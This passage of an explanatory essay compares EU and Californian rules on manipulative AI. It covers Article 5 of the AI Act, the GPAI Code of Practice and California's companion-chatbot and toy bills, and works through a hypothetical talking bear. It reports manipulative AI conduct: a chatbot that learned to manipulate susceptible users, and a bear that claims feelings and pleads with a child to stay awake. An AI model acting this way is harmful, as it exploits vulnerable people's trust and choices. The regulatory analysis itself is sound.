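*Subliminal* techniques are ones people don't consciously notice, such as an image that flashes past too quickly or a voice hidden under other sounds. *Purposefully manipulative* techniques exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation. *Deceptive* techniques mislead people in ways that undermine their free choice. The ban can still apply if a person knows about the technique but can't resist it. On this point the guidelines are closer to Klenk than to Carroll and colleagues, who think manipulation probably has to be covert.

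Under the guidelines, "purposefully" does not require intent. The ban applies even if an AI system manipulates people without its provider meaning it to, unless the result was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions. An inspector therefore doesn't have to establish what a language model was trying to do. The Commission's original proposal was narrower, covering only subliminal techniques in systems intended to change behaviour.

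The third condition comes close to treating influence as a difference, since it compares a person's decision with the one they would otherwise have made, so it also needs a baseline. The guidelines draw on older EU consumer law, which requires showing only that a practice is *likely* to sway an average consumer. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that an average consumer is a poor guide when an AI tailors its messages to individuals. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, for instance, learned to manipulate only the few users who were susceptible.

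Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, whether it is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and whether it builds up over time.

### Inside and outside the ban

The guidelines give examples of what the ban covers and what it doesn't. Personalised advertising, for instance, isn't inherently manipulative, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The table includes this example and some that the Future of Privacy Forum describes.

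| Example | Treatment in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| A toy keeps children interested by encouraging them to complete riskier and riskier challenges | Banned |
| A system targets older people with deceptive offers or scams | Banned |
| A therapy chatbot gets people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products | Banned |
| A system aims advertisements for predatory loans at poor postcodes | Banned |
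| A video contains messages that flash by too quickly to notice | Banned if it also distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm |
| A music service detects listeners' moods and picks songs to match, but limits the depressing ones | Allowed |
| A chatbot makes something up after its provider has warned that this can happen | Allowed |
| A system appeals to emotions, but openly and with accurate information | Allowed |
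| A company personalises its advertisements | Not manipulative in itself |

Most of the examples of banned practices would harm someone's body or finances. Changing people's political views is much harder to fit under the ban. The guidelines extend the ban to subliminal techniques that shape people's opinions and values, a criterion the Future of Privacy Forum considers highly subjective. The Forum also suggests that political targeting could affect citizens significantly without doing them significant *harm*.

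Article 5 would therefore probably allow most of the persuasion that researchers have measured in text conversations. When an AI moves someone's opinion by 10 points with a long list of mostly accurate facts, it is hard to identify a forbidden technique or a significant harm. The embodied restriction would stop that conversation regardless of technique or harm. People who want to limit how much AIs influence public opinion will find Article 5 far too weak, but those who want everyone to be free to hear a good argument may think it is about right.

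The EU deals with influence on a larger scale through the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. The other three are loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

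The Code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what people do or believe by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers with persuasion, deception or personalised messages. It particularly emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Before releasing a model, developers assess the risk, reduce it if necessary and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody has to show that a particular person changed their mind or came to harm. But the developer makes the first judgment about its own product, and the result depends on tests of propensity and efficacy, whose findings can conflict, as Akbulut and colleagues found.

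### Who enforces the European ban

National authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025. A company that breaks it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Future of Privacy Forum describes enforcement as highly fragmented, and knew of no announced action under Europe's ban as of about February 2026. MediaLaws' *Talking Toys* adds that, for these toys, the authorities for product safety, data protection and AI have overlapping duties and don't coordinate them. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 always requires an assessment of the specific situation.

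The EU amended Article 5 in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. The new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, and the 2025 guidelines don't cover them, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes. One bans "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of people. It covers what a system produces, so enforcers don't have to show that anyone made a distorted decision. The amendment is some evidence that legislators prefer a more specific ban when they can name the product they object to.

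### The bear that doesn't want to say goodbye

Suppose a seven-year-old, Mia, has a talking bear. When she says she has to go to sleep, it replies that it will be sad and frightened in the dark, and asks her to stay for one more story. Her friend Leo has a chatbot app on a phone that gives the same reply in the same voice.

If Mia lives in California and SB 867 is in force, the company that sold her family the bear broke the law by selling it. The sale would be illegal whatever the bear told her, even if it had wished her goodnight and stopped talking. The law doesn't cover Leo's app.

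The other laws treat the bear and the app alike:

| Law | Mia's bear | Leo's app |
|---|---|---|
| SB 867 | Illegal to make or sell | Not covered |
| SB 243, during 2026 | A reminder every three hours, if the operator knows she is a minor | The same |
| SB 1119, from July 2027 | The operator must take reasonable measures against such pleas | The same |
| Article 5 | Illegal if the pleas distort her behaviour and significant harm is likely | The same |

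SB 1119 closely fits the bear's reply, because the bear claimed to have feelings and discouraged Mia from taking a break. But the law requires operators to take reasonable measures, so an operator that had tested its chatbot carefully might not be liable for an occasional lapse. Since the law applies to companion chatbots in general, it would still cover talking bears after the toy ban expires in 2031.

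If Mia lives in France instead, Article 5(1)(b) bans the bear only if it meets all of the article's conditions. The bear plausibly exploits her age, since a seven-year-old may believe that a bear can be lonely. Suppose the chance that she goes to sleep on time is 0.8 if the bear wishes her goodnight and 0.5 if it pleads with her. The pleading lowers that chance by 0.3, which seems large enough to count as material distortion.

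The harm is much less clear. If she loses 40 minutes of sleep when she stays for another story, the pleading reduces her sleep by 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes a night on average. Nobody would call that significant harm on a single evening, but over a year it adds up to 73 hours. The guidelines take into account harm that builds up, and treat some risks as unacceptable for children that would be acceptable for adults. But they don't set a number of hours at which the bear becomes illegal. Their example of a banned toy is a clearer case, because that toy urges children to do dangerous things.

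The baseline also matters. Without a talking bear, Mia might have stayed awake reading comics. If her chance of sleeping on time would have been 0.6 in that case, the pleading bear changes it by only 0.1, and a bear that wishes her goodnight raises it.

A body could affect the result indirectly. Mia can take the bear to bed and hug it, so its pleas may be harder to ignore than pleas from Leo's phone. But an authority would need evidence of that, and existing experiments on robots' influence give mixed results and mostly involve adults.

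### What someone has to prove

To show that the bear breaks SB 867, someone has to prove that it is a toy for under-16s, that it includes a companion chatbot and that the company made or sold it. Apart from disputes about what counts as a companion chatbot, this is simple. They could buy one, read the box and talk to the bear for an afternoon, without studying any children.

Proving that the bear breaks Article 5 is much harder. An authority could try to measure the distortion with an experiment. Detecting a drop from 0.8 to 0.5 by the usual standard takes about 40 children in each group, which is manageable, but the researchers would have to expose one group to a toy they suspected of harming children. Showing that lost sleep had harmed the children could take months.

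The authority could instead use the company's records of real conversations, but the bear might plead mostly with children who were already reluctant to sleep. Article 5 makes the task somewhat easier, because an *aim* of distorting behaviour is enough and harm only has to be reasonably likely. If the bear's instructions tell it to keep children talking for as long as possible, those instructions could be better evidence than an experiment, but the authority would need access to the company's files to find them.

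SB 1119 is meant to provide that kind of access. Starting by 2029, independent auditors must check operators' safeguards, and operators must give them the documents they need. But companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032, which would leave out many toy makers.

A toy can violate SB 867 without harming anyone, but only someone who has been injured can sue under the penalties it borrows. This weakens the ban and makes its contrast with Europe's less sharp. If Mia loves her bear and sleeps well, her parents may have no case, unless a court accepts that paying for an illegal toy is itself an injury. Public prosecutors might be able to use California's general law against unfair business practices instead, because SB 243 leaves other laws in place.

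The penalties also differ greatly. Suppose a company sells 10,000 bears in California, and 20 families prove an injury but no large losses. If each sale counts as one violation, the company owes them $20,000 plus legal fees under SB 867. A court order to stop selling the bears would probably hurt it more. Under SB 1119, a negligent violation affecting all 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million. Violations of SB 867 are the easiest to prove of any of these laws, but the penalties may be among the lowest.

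A company could avoid SB 867 by moving the same character to a tablet or marketing the bear to adults, without changing what it says. Children who would have talked to a bear might then talk to an app, and the ban would have moved the influence to another device without reducing it. Repackaging the bear wouldn't avoid Article 5. The company would have to make the bear less manipulative, or at least make the harm harder to prove.

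SB 867 is relatively easy to apply because toys are physical objects. An inspector can find them in a shop, and a court can order the shop to stop selling them. The embodied restriction would let AI influence people through physical objects and try to prevent it from influencing them in other ways. An inspector could download a popular app like Leo's, but no product in a shop would lead them to an agent that emails strangers from a private computer, or to a slanted writing assistant whose suggestions reach readers under someone else's name.
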